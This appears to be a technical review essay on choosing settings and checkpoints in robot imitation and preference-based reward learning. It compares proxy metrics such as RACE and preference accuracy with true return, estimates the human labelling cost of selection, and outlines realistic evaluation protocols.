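A random pick would find the best of 12 checkpoints 8% of the time, so action error did worse than chance here. Selecting by action error led to a good choice in the chess study, which used a different robot and training method, but a user can't know in advance which result to expect.

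RACE's lead over validation loss comes entirely from two of the eight tasks. On the can-sorting task, validation loss chose almost the worst checkpoint, with a regret of 0.98, while RACE's regret was 0.04. On the coffee task, validation loss had a regret of 0.70 and RACE 0.18. On the other six tasks, validation loss did slightly better, with an average regret of 0.04 to RACE's 0.07. Because RACE's regret was never above 0.18, it is useful to someone who cannot tell beforehand whether validation loss will fail on a new task.

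RACE also did better than validation loss when the recordings came from a trained policy's successful rollouts instead of demonstrations. Its average regret was 0.11, against 0.40 for validation loss. When the team added random noise to the policy's actions, regret was 0.08 for RACE and 0.61 for validation loss. The averages without added noise may contain a mistake, because the published RACE results for sorting cans and for tidying a drawer are identical to the last digit.

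Another experiment tested whether RACE detects the mistakes that matter for success. The team disturbed one trained policy in two ways, either slightly at every step or strongly as the robot aligns a lid with a box. Both disturbances changed the action error by about 2.5%. The slight one lowered success by 4 points and the RACE score by 1%, while the strong one lowered success by 40 points and the RACE score by 53%.

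Kim and colleagues tested ten checkpoints per task on a real arm, using a diffusion policy for three tasks and $\pi_{0.5}$ for three others. With 30 rollouts per checkpoint, this took 1,800 rollouts. Validation loss and action error ranked the diffusion policy's checkpoints nearly backwards, but ranked the $\pi_{0.5}$ checkpoints moderately well. RACE did better for both policies. For putting an apple in a bowl, its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by success.

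These real tests used 20 demonstrations for training and 30 for scoring, so a user would have to record more demonstrations to choose a policy than to train it. Adding some of the 30 to the training data might have improved the policy more than choosing its best checkpoint did. Kim and colleagues also did not compare RACE with keeping the last checkpoint, which would have taken the least effort.

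### How were RACE's own settings chosen?

RACE's real-robot results use "task-specific scoring settings", and the main simulation results almost certainly do too, since their averages match those the team reports for a tuned version. Kim and colleagues do not say what they tuned the settings against. They probably tuned them to agree with the measured success rates, because those were available for every checkpoint and the paper describes no other way of judging a setting.

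If so, choosing a checkpoint with RACE still relied indirectly on true success. On a real task, the settings would have depended on 300 rollouts, and someone who has already run those knows which checkpoint is best and doesn't need RACE. Tuning can also exaggerate how well RACE agrees with true success, because with only ten checkpoints per task, some combination of settings may match their order by luck.

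The team measured how much the tuning matters in simulation. Averaged over all three kinds of recording, regret was 0.09 with settings tuned for each task and 0.135 with one configuration for all tasks. When only the number of similar observations varied by task, it was 0.11. Even the shared configuration had lower regret than off-manifold norm (about 0.20) and validation loss (about 0.42), so tuning for each task does not explain all of RACE's advantage. But the shared settings may also have come from these eight tasks. A fairer test would choose the settings on some tasks and use them to rank checkpoints on others, before anyone had measured success there.

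Kim and colleagues present RACE as a way to decide which checkpoints to try on the robot, and they advise testing the chosen ones before use. In their simulations with held-out demonstrations, the best of 12 checkpoints was among RACE's top five in 95% of runs. At 30 rollouts each, testing five checkpoints instead of 12 would take 150 rollouts instead of 360, but the final choice would still depend on true task success.

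## How far do preference-learning scores fall when settings are chosen by preference accuracy?

Researchers who learn a reward from comparisons can choose settings without the true reward by holding out some of the teacher's answers and checking how often the learned reward agrees with them. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the only paper that directly tests this method against the true return. With the standard training method, choosing settings by agreement with the teacher lowered the return by 4% on one simulated robot, 6% on another and 44% on a third.

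### What preference accuracy measures

*Preference accuracy* is the share of held-out comparisons in which the learned reward gives the preferred clip the higher total:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat r(\text{preferred clip}_i) > \hat r(\text{other clip}_i)\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a reward that ranks pairs at random scores about 50%. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) call accuracy the main measure of learned rewards for language models, largely because human answers are enough to compute it. It is also quick, since a user can compare 25 reward networks before training a policy on any of them.

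Accuracy on human answers is a coarse measure. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for their robots. If a user holds back 70 of these, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the user can't reliably distinguish it from 90% or 96%. And if one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even a perfect reward would agree with only about 95% of the answers.

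### 93% accuracy and 1% success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how poor a reward chosen by preference accuracy can be. They tuned the reward network's learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) on held-out comparisons, and stopped training when the error on those comparisons had not fallen for ten epochs. For each task, a scripted teacher supplied 52,326 comparisons of behaviour from an expert policy that took random actions at varying rates. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

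| Task for a robot arm | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. In the recorded behaviour, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network learned to add a little reward for speed. This hardly affected its accuracy, because no recorded arm moved as fast as the spinning one. But reinforcement learning maximizes the learned reward, and a spinning arm could get a total of 45, while the arm that reached its target got 3.

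In nearly every recording of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's therefore predicted the teacher's answers about as well as the distance between them did. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

Held-out comparisons can't reveal such errors if they show the same kind of behaviour as the training comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that a reward also has to be reliable for the behaviour that training on it will produce, which is not in the test set.

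Accuracy was also a poor guide to which learned reward was better. Some of Tien and colleagues' networks reached 99.5% accuracy but led to worse policies than networks that learned from fewer comparisons and reached 98.5%. When the scripted teacher skipped pairs in which both clips were bad, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect teacher, but the policies were far worse.

However, Tien and colleagues picked these three tasks because the problem occurs there, so their results don't show how common it is. They also used a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PEBBLE and similar systems keep collecting comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour, and a teacher who saw the spinning arm would rank it lower. And because they never selected settings on the true return, nobody knows how much of the lost success better settings would have recovered.

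### Right order, wrong sizes

Preference accuracy depends only on which clip gets the higher total reward, but a policy is trained on the totals themselves. Suppose the true return is 0 for an episode in which a robot falls, 8 for one in which it walks and 10 for one in which it runs, while a learned reward gives 0, 1 and 10. The learned reward orders every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. A policy that always walks has an average true return of 8, and one that runs half the time and falls half the time has an average of 5. Under the learned reward the averages are 1 and 5, so training on it favours the second policy.

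Training can also be slow even when the learned reward ranks behaviors correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the learned reward is nearly the same for everything the starting policy does, the true reward rises slowly during training. The same learned reward may vary a lot for one starting policy and little for another, so an accuracy score computed without the policy can't show whether this problem will occur.

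Some mistakes lower preference accuracy without doing harm. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of policy, a wrong reward has a negligible effect if the starting policy almost never produces the behaviour being rewarded. Scoring mediocre behaviour too low can even help, because training may otherwise get stuck on it for a long time. The researchers designed versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

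Selecting by a poor signal lowers scores only slightly when the candidates are about equally good. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models for language models, with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%. Language models trained on them with reinforcement learning scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate reward model produced the highest score, and choosing the most accurate one would have given a score 0.9 points lower.

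### One method, two ways of tuning

Hong and colleagues wanted to fix the problem of sizes. Let $d$ be the preferred clip's total minus the other clip's total. The standard loss for a comparison is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, and theirs is

$$\tau\log\bigl(1+e^{-d/\tau}\bigr)+\rho\,\tau.$$

The scale $\tau$ is fitted separately for every comparison, between a lower limit of 0.1 and an upper limit that the researcher sets, and $\rho$ is a constant. If the teacher prefers a clip with probability $p$, the loss is lowest at

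$$d = \tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The standard loss always has $\tau = 1$. In the new loss, $\tau$ goes to its upper limit for clear preferences and to its lower limit for doubtful ones. With an upper limit of 3 and one of the tested constants, a preference of 95% gives a difference of 8.8 instead of 2.9, and a preference of 60% gives 0.04 instead of 0.41.

They tested both losses on PyBullet's HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, which are harder versions of the Gym robots. A scripted teacher compared clips of the robot's recent behaviour throughout the 3 million steps of training, and they set aside some of the clips to measure accuracy. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

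Hong and colleagues then chose the settings in two ways, by the policy's highest true return and by the learned reward's highest average accuracy over the first million steps. They used single-step clips in the main experiments and repeated the experiments with 25-step clips in an appendix.

| Clip length | Robot | Standard loss, chosen by return | Standard loss, chosen by accuracy | Drop | New loss, chosen by return | New loss, chosen by accuracy | Drop |
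|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,621 | 3.8% | 2,875 | 2,865 | 0.4% |
| 1 step | Ant | 2,918 | 2,751 | 5.7% | 3,177 | 3,009 | 5.3% |
| 1 step | Hopper | 1,325 | 745 | 43.8% | 1,692 | 1,135 | 32.9% |
| 25 steps | HalfCheetah | 2,576 | 2,564 | 0.4% | 2,690 | 2,609 | 3.0% |
| 25 steps | Ant | 2,833 | 2,738 | 3.3% | 2,960 | 2,917 | 1.5% |
| 25 steps | Hopper | 883 | 797 | 9.8% | 1,026 | 1,026 | 0% |

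The large drop on Hopper comes from the number of passes through the comparisons, the only setting the team varied for the standard loss on this robot. They tried one, three and five passes. Five gave the highest return, with an accuracy of 92.1%. Three gave the highest accuracy, 93.2%, but its return was 580 points lower. If one pass returned more than about 165, as it probably did given the other two returns, picking one of the three at random would have done better on average than picking by accuracy.

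The drop on Hopper was smaller with 25-step clips than with single steps, mainly because the best return was lower, at 883 compared with 1,325. Selecting settings by preference accuracy gave similar returns in both cases, 797 with clips and 745 with single steps.

Hong and colleagues have only weak support for their conclusion that their loss makes selection by accuracy safer. With single-step clips, scores fell by about the same number of points under both losses on Ant (167 and 168) and on Hopper (580 and 557), and the new loss's percentage drops are smaller partly because its scores started higher. With 25-step clips, the HalfCheetah score fell more under the new loss than under the standard one.

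The new loss scored higher than the standard one in every row, whichever way the team chose the settings. But part of its lead may come from a larger search. Its two extra settings gave the team 72 configurations to try on HalfCheetah and Ant, compared with 12 for the standard loss, and 18 compared with 3 on Hopper.

Choosing the loss by accuracy would sometimes have meant choosing the worse one. With 25-step clips, the standard loss had the highest accuracy on all three robots, by 0.6 to 1.1 points, but the lower return. A user who chose both the loss and its settings by accuracy would have got a return 5% below the best available on HalfCheetah, 8% below on Ant and 22% below on Hopper.

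### What the comparison leaves open

The true return may still have influenced the scores reported for settings selected by accuracy. Hong and colleagues report the "highest return of the corresponding policy", and they measured returns every 10,000 steps, or 300 times per run. If "highest" means the best of those measurements, they used accuracy to select the configuration but still used the true return to select the checkpoint. A user without a reward function would have to pick a checkpoint some other way, and would probably get less than 745 on Hopper. Reporting the peak also hides any later collapse, so the real gap between the two ways of choosing settings could be wider than the table suggests.

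Luck could make the gap look wider than it is, since the team doesn't report retraining the winning configurations on new seeds. Averaging over ten seeds limits this effect, but luck may still account for much of the drop on HalfCheetah and Ant, where the differences are small and the published averages have no margins of error.

The accuracies are hard to compare because each configuration's learned reward was tested on clips from its own robot. Two clips are easier to tell apart when the robot sometimes falls and sometimes runs than when it runs steadily, so a better policy can lower the measured accuracy. Hussenot and colleagues had a similar problem with imitation returns, because each run's discriminator set its own scale. Scoring all the learned rewards on one shared set of comparisons would remove the difference in test clips, but the set would leave out behaviour that only some of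 the robots had discovered.

The published accuracies are also inconsistent for the standard loss on Ant. One table lists a return of 2,917.81 with an accuracy of 85.57%, and another lists the same return with 90.08%. This 4.5-point difference is larger than the 2.4-point gap between the two chosen configurations on that robot.

Selecting on accuracy would probably work less well with human answers, because the scripted teacher made no mistakes and a person could hardly judge single-step clips.

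The comparison can't support an estimate of the typical drop because it covers three robots and one of them accounts for most of the loss. It does show that choosing settings by preference accuracy can lose nearly half the return even when labels are plentiful and perfect. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had hardly studied the mismatch between accuracy and policy performance, and no later study appears to have tuned the same robot-control method both by preference accuracy and by true reward.

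### Where accuracy pointed the right way

Preference accuracy did better in a study with human answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) collected people's preferences between short clips in a grid world. It compared the usual formula for predicting them, which uses each clip's total reward, with one based on how far the moves in each clip fall short of the best possible ones.

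The two formulas give different rankings for a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and a clip of a car avoiding a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash, while the second includes a penalty for the scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second. A network that adds up rewards can match that preference only if it gives scraping the wall a higher total than driving towards it, but the true reward gives scraping a lower total.

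The alternative formula predicted people's answers better and also led to better policies, so choosing between the formulas by how well they predicted the answers would have picked the right one. But the two formulas represented different ideas about people and were compared in a single grid world. A difference of that kind may be easier to detect than the difference between three and five passes through the data.

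### What recent studies select on

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use a broader test of a learned reward. They rank 500 whole episodes by the learned reward and by the true one, and measure how well the rankings agree. Using whole episodes avoids the problem of clips that end before the crash. But their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, equals twice the accuracy minus one when there are no ties, so it too ignores the sizes of the differences. The episodes also come from a policy in training on the true reward, and that training does not push the policy toward the learned reward's errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the measure only to report results. A user could compute it from a person's ranking, but ranking 500 episodes by hand would be tedious.

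Other recent studies still judge settings by how the policy performs. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) varies the weight on its preference loss over four Walker tasks and keeps 100 as the default because it "consistently yields the strongest results", presumably in true return. The paper also reports that performance hardly changed with this weight, in which case the choice gained little. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) likewise found that its two reward weights mattered little on one Hopper dataset. That study trained on human answers and scored its policies by the environment's reward. On the pen-turning task, normalised returns within a batch of ten test episodes ranged from slightly below zero to 179, so a choice between checkpoints based on ten such episodes would mostly be luck.

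People can also judge the finished policies. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of episodes without knowing which policy had produced them or what reward they had earned. Training on the reasons behind preferences as well as the preferences raised a policy's preference rate from 33% to 65% with one setting and from 23% to 67% with another. The study used these judgements to report results, though differences this large would be enough to guide the choice of configuration.

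In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learn one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and the moments at which a supervisor would have stopped the robot. The main text says that they tuned two weights by "standard model selection" and that performance was stable over a wide range of values. An appendix describes the tuning for the experiments in which every combination of feedback had the same budget, which on most tasks was 64 pieces of simulated feedback. For each of eleven feedback combinations on each of six tasks, they ran 125 to 200 trials, trained the reward with 10 or 20 seeds per trial, and scored each trial by the true return of the resulting policies.

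On LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft must land, the search also chose the reinforcement learning settings. This may partly explain why the policy that learned from demonstrations alone scored 115.7, on a scale where a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 100. Baur and colleagues tuned every method with the same procedure, so their comparison between methods is fairer than those in many studies. They could have held back some of the feedback and kept the settings that predicted it best, but with 64 pieces in total, they had very little to hold back.

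## How much of the claimed saving in supervision survives?

Most of the saving can survive if picking the final policy takes only a hundred or so scored episodes, but there may be none left if it takes several thousand. Papers on imitation and preference learning usually count only the labels used in training, such as 11 demonstrations or 700 comparisons. But the scores researchers use to choose settings and checkpoints are labels too, and a user without a reward function would need a person to watch those episodes and score them.

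### 11 demonstrations and 25,000 scored episodes

Hussenot and colleagues simulate practitioners, so the labels used for selection are easy to count. Picking one of 25 final policies by true return, with 50 episodes per policy, takes 25 × 50 = 1,250 scored episodes. Early stopping requires scoring 20 checkpoints per run, which raises the total to 25 × 20 × 50 = 25,000. In both cases, the policies for a Gym robot learned from 11 demonstrations.

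Gym episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so the larger count can reach 25 million scored steps. Each training run of adversarial imitation or PWIL lasts 1 million steps, and the whole sweep takes 25 million, so the robot may spend as many steps on testing as on training. Choosing among cloned policies by their return takes as many test episodes.

A full Humanoid episode lasts 15 seconds. Someone would need 104 hours to watch 25,000 of them, and less than three minutes to watch the 11 demonstrations.

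The counts for preference learning are also high. Hong and colleagues tested the policy 300 times during each training run, with 20 episodes per test, or 6,000 scored episodes per run. For the standard loss on each of HalfCheetah and Ant, they tried 12 configurations with ten seeds each, so the sweep used 720,000 episodes per robot.

Hong and colleagues also used many training labels. At each training step, the scripted teacher labelled every pair of clips in a small batch. A batch of 64 clips contains 2,016 pairs, almost three times as many answers as Christiano and colleagues used for an entire robotics task. Hong and colleagues were studying loss functions and did not need to limit the number of labels, but a user who copied their procedure would need far more than a few hundred answers.

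| What the practitioner chooses | Training labels | Selection labels |
|---|---|---|
| One of 25 imitation policies, by true return | 11 demonstrations | 1,250 scored episodes |
| One of 500 imitation checkpoints, by true return | 11 demonstrations | 25,000 scored episodes |
| One of 500 imitation checkpoints, by state divergence | 11 demonstrations | None, but 5,000 unscored episodes |
| One of 300 checkpoints in a preference-learning run | 2,016 comparisons per batch | 6,000 scored episodes |
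| One of 12 preference-learning configurations, with ten seeds each | 2,016 comparisons per batch, in 120 runs | 720,000 scored episodes |

### Why these counts overstate the cost

Researchers score many episodes because they want precise results, but a user could manage with far fewer. In the earlier example of 25 robot-arm policies whose success rates differ by about 10 points, choosing with 50 episodes per policy (1,250 in total) gains about 16 points over a random pick. Choosing with five episodes per policy (125 in total) still gains about 8 points, half as much.

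Selecting one of 500 candidates also conveys little information, at most $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits. In contrast, 700 preference answers can convey up to about 500 bits, even if one answer in ten is random.

Choosing one of 500 policies provides at most about nine bits of information, which is too little to teach a robot to walk from nothing. Selection can only find a policy as good as the training procedure produces about once in 500 tries. If the 500 policies were random, the best of them would almost certainly fall over. So if the chosen policy walks well, it learned most of that ability from the demonstrations.

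However, a few bits can make a large difference when training is unreliable. On Humanoid, the choice of settings moved adversarial imitation from near failure to better than the demonstrator. The nine bits also cover only the final choice. A researcher can add as much as one more bit each time she uses the true return to decide whether to keep a component, and she may make dozens of such decisions while developing a method.

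Scoring an episode may also take less effort than giving a demonstration. Anyone can see whether a robot has put a nut on a rod, but demonstrating the task takes someone who can steer the arm. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge that a program or a human rater can sometimes judge success even when nobody can write a reward for every step. They restricted their study to tasks where such a judgement is unavailable, too expensive or likely to bias the policy. A user who can check success easily and reliably is working on a task outside that set, and has less reason to avoid selecting on true success.

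Finally, one search for good settings can serve several tasks, though settings borrowed from another robot often work worse. The choice of checkpoint is harder to reuse. When Hussenot and colleagues stopped training at the point that had worked best on other tasks, the results were almost always worse than without early stopping. A user who relies on early stopping therefore needs new supervision to choose a checkpoint for every task.

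### Pricing the labels

These considerations fit into a formula for the human work that one task requires:

$$C = p_d n_d + p_c n_c + p_s\left(\frac{n_{\text{set}}}{R} + n_{\text{stop}}\right)$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of demonstrations, $n_c$ the number of comparisons, $n_{\text{set}}$ the number of episodes scored to choose settings, and $n_{\text{stop}}$ the number scored to choose a checkpoint. One demonstration takes time $p_d$, one comparison $p_c$, and one scored episode $p_s$. The reuse factor $R$ is the number of tasks that share the same settings. It doesn't divide $n_{\text{stop}}$, because each task needs its own checkpoint.

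Papers usually report only the first two terms, which add up to the training cost $C_{\text{train}}$. If $C_0$ is the cost of doing without the method, for example by writing a reward function, then the share of the claimed saving that survives is

$$\frac{C_0 - C}{C_0 - C_{\text{train}}}.$$

Suppose an engineer would need 40 hours to write and debug a reward, while a demonstration takes five minutes and a comparison four seconds. Assume also that scoring an episode takes half a minute in simulation and two minutes on a physical arm, including the reset. All of these times are assumptions except the four seconds, which is about how long Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed.

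| Saving that survives | Training labels | Selection labels | Total hours | Hours saved | Share of claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 11 demonstrations | 100 episodes in simulation | 1.8 | 38.2 | 98% |
| Some | 11 demonstrations | 1,250 episodes on an arm, for two tasks | 21.8 | 18.2 | 47% |
| None | 700 comparisons | 6,000 episodes in simulation | 50.8 | −10.8 | None |

In the first case, a proxy metric narrows 25 policies to five, and a person scores 20 episodes of each. This only works if the proxy keeps a good policy among the five. There is some encouraging evidence from a related problem, choosing training data. *DataMIL* (2025) selects the most useful tenth of a mixed set of robot demonstrations, using either a proxy or true rollouts of trained policies. On four simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, success was only slightly lower with the proxy than with true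 rollouts. But choosing data is different from choosing a checkpoint, and proxies for checkpoints have a mixed record.

The second case uses the smaller of the two Hussenot counts. Scoring 1,250 episodes on the arm takes almost 42 hours, which would eliminate the saving on a single task. Two tasks share the settings, so half of that time counts against each. This assumes the settings work equally well on both.

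In the third case, the user collects 700 answers in 47 minutes, then tests one training run as often as Hong and colleagues did to find the best checkpoint. Scoring the 6,000 episodes takes 50 hours, longer than writing the reward would have taken. A full sweep of 120 runs would take 6,000 hours, or about three working years.

At half a minute per episode, the saving from 11 demonstrations disappears after about 4,700 scored episodes, which is between the two Hussenot counts. The result also depends heavily on $C_0$. If an engineer could write the reward in four hours, the first case would still keep 73% of the claimed saving, but in the other two the user would have done better to write the reward. If nobody can write the reward, as with scrambling an egg, $C_0$ has no sensible value, but the total $C$ is still useful for comparing two methods that both learn from people.

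### The missing control

A researcher who can score 25,000 episodes on the true reward could also train a policy on those scores. The natural control is therefore reinforcement learning with the same number of true-reward evaluations that the imitation method used for model selection.

Neither Hussenot and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report this control, which would limit reinforcement learning to as many true rewards as the other method used for selection. The ceiling in B-Pref is different because reinforcement learning can use as many true rewards as it needs.

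Judging by the step counts, the control could be a strong competitor. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained experts for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with 1 million steps of reinforcement learning on the true reward. Choosing among 25 final policies can use up to 1.25 million scored steps on the same robots, and choosing among 500 checkpoints up to 25 million. Either number of steps could be enough to train one such expert, and the larger could be enough to train 25.

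This comparison is too favourable to reinforcement learning. The algorithm received a reward after every step, whereas selection needs only one total per episode. If a person scored each episode once, 1,250 episodes would give 1,250 scores instead of 1.25 million rewards, and learning to walk from so few would be much harder. A fair control would give reinforcement learning the same kind of score as selection, as well as the same number of them. Reinforcement learning also has its own settings, and any episodes used to tune them should count towards its total.

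The control should also get the demonstrations, because the user already has them. It could start from a cloned policy and improve it with reinforcement learning on the scored episodes. Choosing among imitation policies would probably do better than this control with 100 scored episodes, which are too few for reinforcement learning to do much, but might well do worse with 25,000. A user who knew the number of episodes at which the two methods perform equally well could decide whether to use her next hundred scores for selection or for training.

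Other fields have the same accounting problem. In semi-supervised learning, a program learns to classify pictures from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, found that many papers on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, trained on 1,000 labels but tuned on about 7,000 more, which a real user would have added to the training data. When they tuned a baseline trained only on labelled pictures as thoroughly as the semi-supervised methods, the methods' advantage shrank. On another set of pictures, one method had originally cut the error from 35% to 12%, but in their tests only from 20% to 16%. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, studied language models that learn a task from a handful of examples in a prompt. Prompts chosen with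 only five examples were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than prompts chosen with many held-out labels. They argue that a method tuned on held-out labels should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the training and held-out labels together, which is equivalent to the equal-reward control.

However, even a small amount of supervision for selection can help. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning with limited labels improved test results on four medical datasets, although Oliver and colleagues had warned that tuning on a realistic number of labels might be futile. They calculated that measuring an error rate to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labels. A more detailed score can also get more information from each label. *DMT* (2020) tuned on 200 pictures, while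 most earlier work on the same data had used 5,000, and it gave correct answers more credit when the network had assigned them higher probability. Similarly, a robot's user could record how far the robot got instead of only whether it succeeded.

### When people do the choosing

Li and colleagues propose a way to choose a policy with few test episodes while a person supervises the robot. They start with five policies trained on recorded data and run one per episode. After trying each policy once, they always run the one with the highest value of

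$$\bar s_i + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average score of policy $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of episodes it has run, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that averages 0.5 over four episodes has a value of 1.0, the same as one that averages 0.8 over 25 episodes. The rule thus gives barely tested policies another chance but wastes few episodes on those that keep doing badly.

On all three robots, the rule came close to the best available score within about 100 episodes. On Walker2d, it reached 0.70, the same as the best of the five policies, while picking at random averaged 0.40. Most of the difference between 100 episodes and the Hussenot study's 1,250 comes from having five candidates instead of 25. The rule used 20 episodes per policy on average, compared with 50 in that study.

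Despite the paper's title, no person took part in these experiments, and the "human" was the expert trained on the true reward. The score was the robot's scaled true return minus a penalty for every step at which its action differed too much from the expert's. A real supervisor would have to make that judgement up to 1,000 times per episode, or 100,000 times in all, and calculating the score would still require the true return. The method would work with a simpler score, such as a rating from one to ten after each episode, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

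Li and colleagues also used the expert's judgements for training, by letting the expert take over when it strongly disagreed with the robot and then training the policy on the expert's actions. After up to 200 episodes, this brought a single policy to 0.88 on Hopper and 0.84 on Walker2d, compared with 0.77 and 0.70 for choosing among five policies. On HalfCheetah, choosing did better, at 0.91 against 0.80. An expert's action contains more information than a score, so the comparison is not equal. The published scores are also hard to reconcile, because the policy improved on Walker2d is described as the worst of the five, yet it started at 0.69, well above the average score of a randomly picked policy.

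In-context preference learning, or *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), uses real people's choices as the main source of supervision. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst, and the language model uses these choices to write six new reward functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five round winners.

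Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds of ICPL take 45 comparisons, and the final choice takes four more, for a total of 49. PEBBLE and two other preference-learning methods did worse than ICPL on the harder tasks even with 15,000 comparisons. On Ant, for example, PEBBLE scored 8.5 and ICPL scored 12.0. A program made the choices in both cases.

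The 49 comparisons convey at most about 27 bits, which would be far too little if the language model had no other information about the task. But it also has the description, the code and whatever it learned about robots in training. The count of 49 includes none of this, though providing it may take a user little more effort than writing a paragraph.

Yu and colleagues also tested two variants that help show what the choices contribute. One generates the same number of reward functions without any feedback. The other, based on an earlier method called Eureka, gives the language model the true task scores so that it can improve the reward functions. Because this variant also trains the same number of policies, it is the study's closest equivalent to an equal-reward control. The table gives the results on the five tasks that people judged (higher is better).

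| Task | No feedback | Choices by people | Choices by true score | Eureka, with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.018 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

Telling the language model only which policy was best and which was worst seems to have been about as useful as giving it the exact scores. Human choices helped less than choices by the true score on four of the five tasks, and on Humanoid and the Allegro hand they were little better than no feedback. Part of any difference may be due to the use of different language models, because the trials with people used GPT-4o and those with choices by the true score used the older GPT-4.

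Yu and colleagues also used the true score to select the results in this table. They took the highest task score that each policy reached during training, then the highest among the six policies in a round, the highest of the five rounds, and finally the highest of five repeats. In the trials with choices by true score, each figure is therefore the highest score reached at any point in 150 training runs. The comparison with no feedback is reasonably fair if both sides get the same treatment. But the table doesn't show how well the policy that a person picked at the end performed, and a user would get that policy.

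One test avoids this problem because it has no true score. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real person, and a volunteer guided the language model by choosing among videos. For comparison, another volunteer picked the best policy from those the language model had produced without feedback. Twenty more people then watched both results in random order, and 17 preferred the one made with feedback. This is strong evidence that the jump made with feedback looked better, but weaker evidence about the method. All 20 people judged the same two policies, and another pair of volunteers might have produced different ones.

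People can choose only what they can judge from a video. Yu and colleagues left a four-legged robot out of the human trials because viewers couldn't tell whether it was following its randomly changing commands. Choosing takes little time, but each round requires training new policies, so volunteers waited several hours for the next six videos.

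## What does a realistic evaluation protocol demand?

A researcher should choose settings and checkpoints using only what a user of her method would have. For a user with 11 demonstrations and a physical robot, this could include held-out demonstrations, unscored rollouts and perhaps a few dozen episodes that somebody scores. The researcher can still report her final policy's true return.

There are four main ways to apply this principle, and researchers can combine them.

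| Protocol | What may guide the choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy metrics only | Demonstrations, comparisons and unscored rollouts | The proxy may pick a bad policy |
| Separate tuning tasks | True return on other tasks, followed by one test on the target task | The result depends on how similar the tasks are |
| Stated evaluation budget | A fixed number of scored episodes or policies on the target task | Somebody has to do the scoring |
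| Separate selection and test sets | True return from some starting positions, followed by a test from others | It removes luck but still uses the true reward |

The most detailed protocols come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded behaviour, with the reward at every step, without letting it act during training. These methods suit power plants and hospitals, where trying out a bad policy could do harm. But *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers usually tuned them by running the candidate policies in a simulator, which defeats the purpose of training offline.

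### Choosing without any scored episodes

Paine and colleagues tested whether recorded data alone can identify a good policy. They trained 256 policies with three algorithms on each of ten simulated tasks. Their best selection signal came from *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict how much reward a policy $\pi$ will collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For every recorded step, training moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards

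$$r_t + \gamma\,Q\bigl(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\bigr),$$

which is the recorded reward plus the network's own prediction for the next state, assuming that the policy acts from there on. As before, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The policy's score is the average prediction over the recorded starting states.

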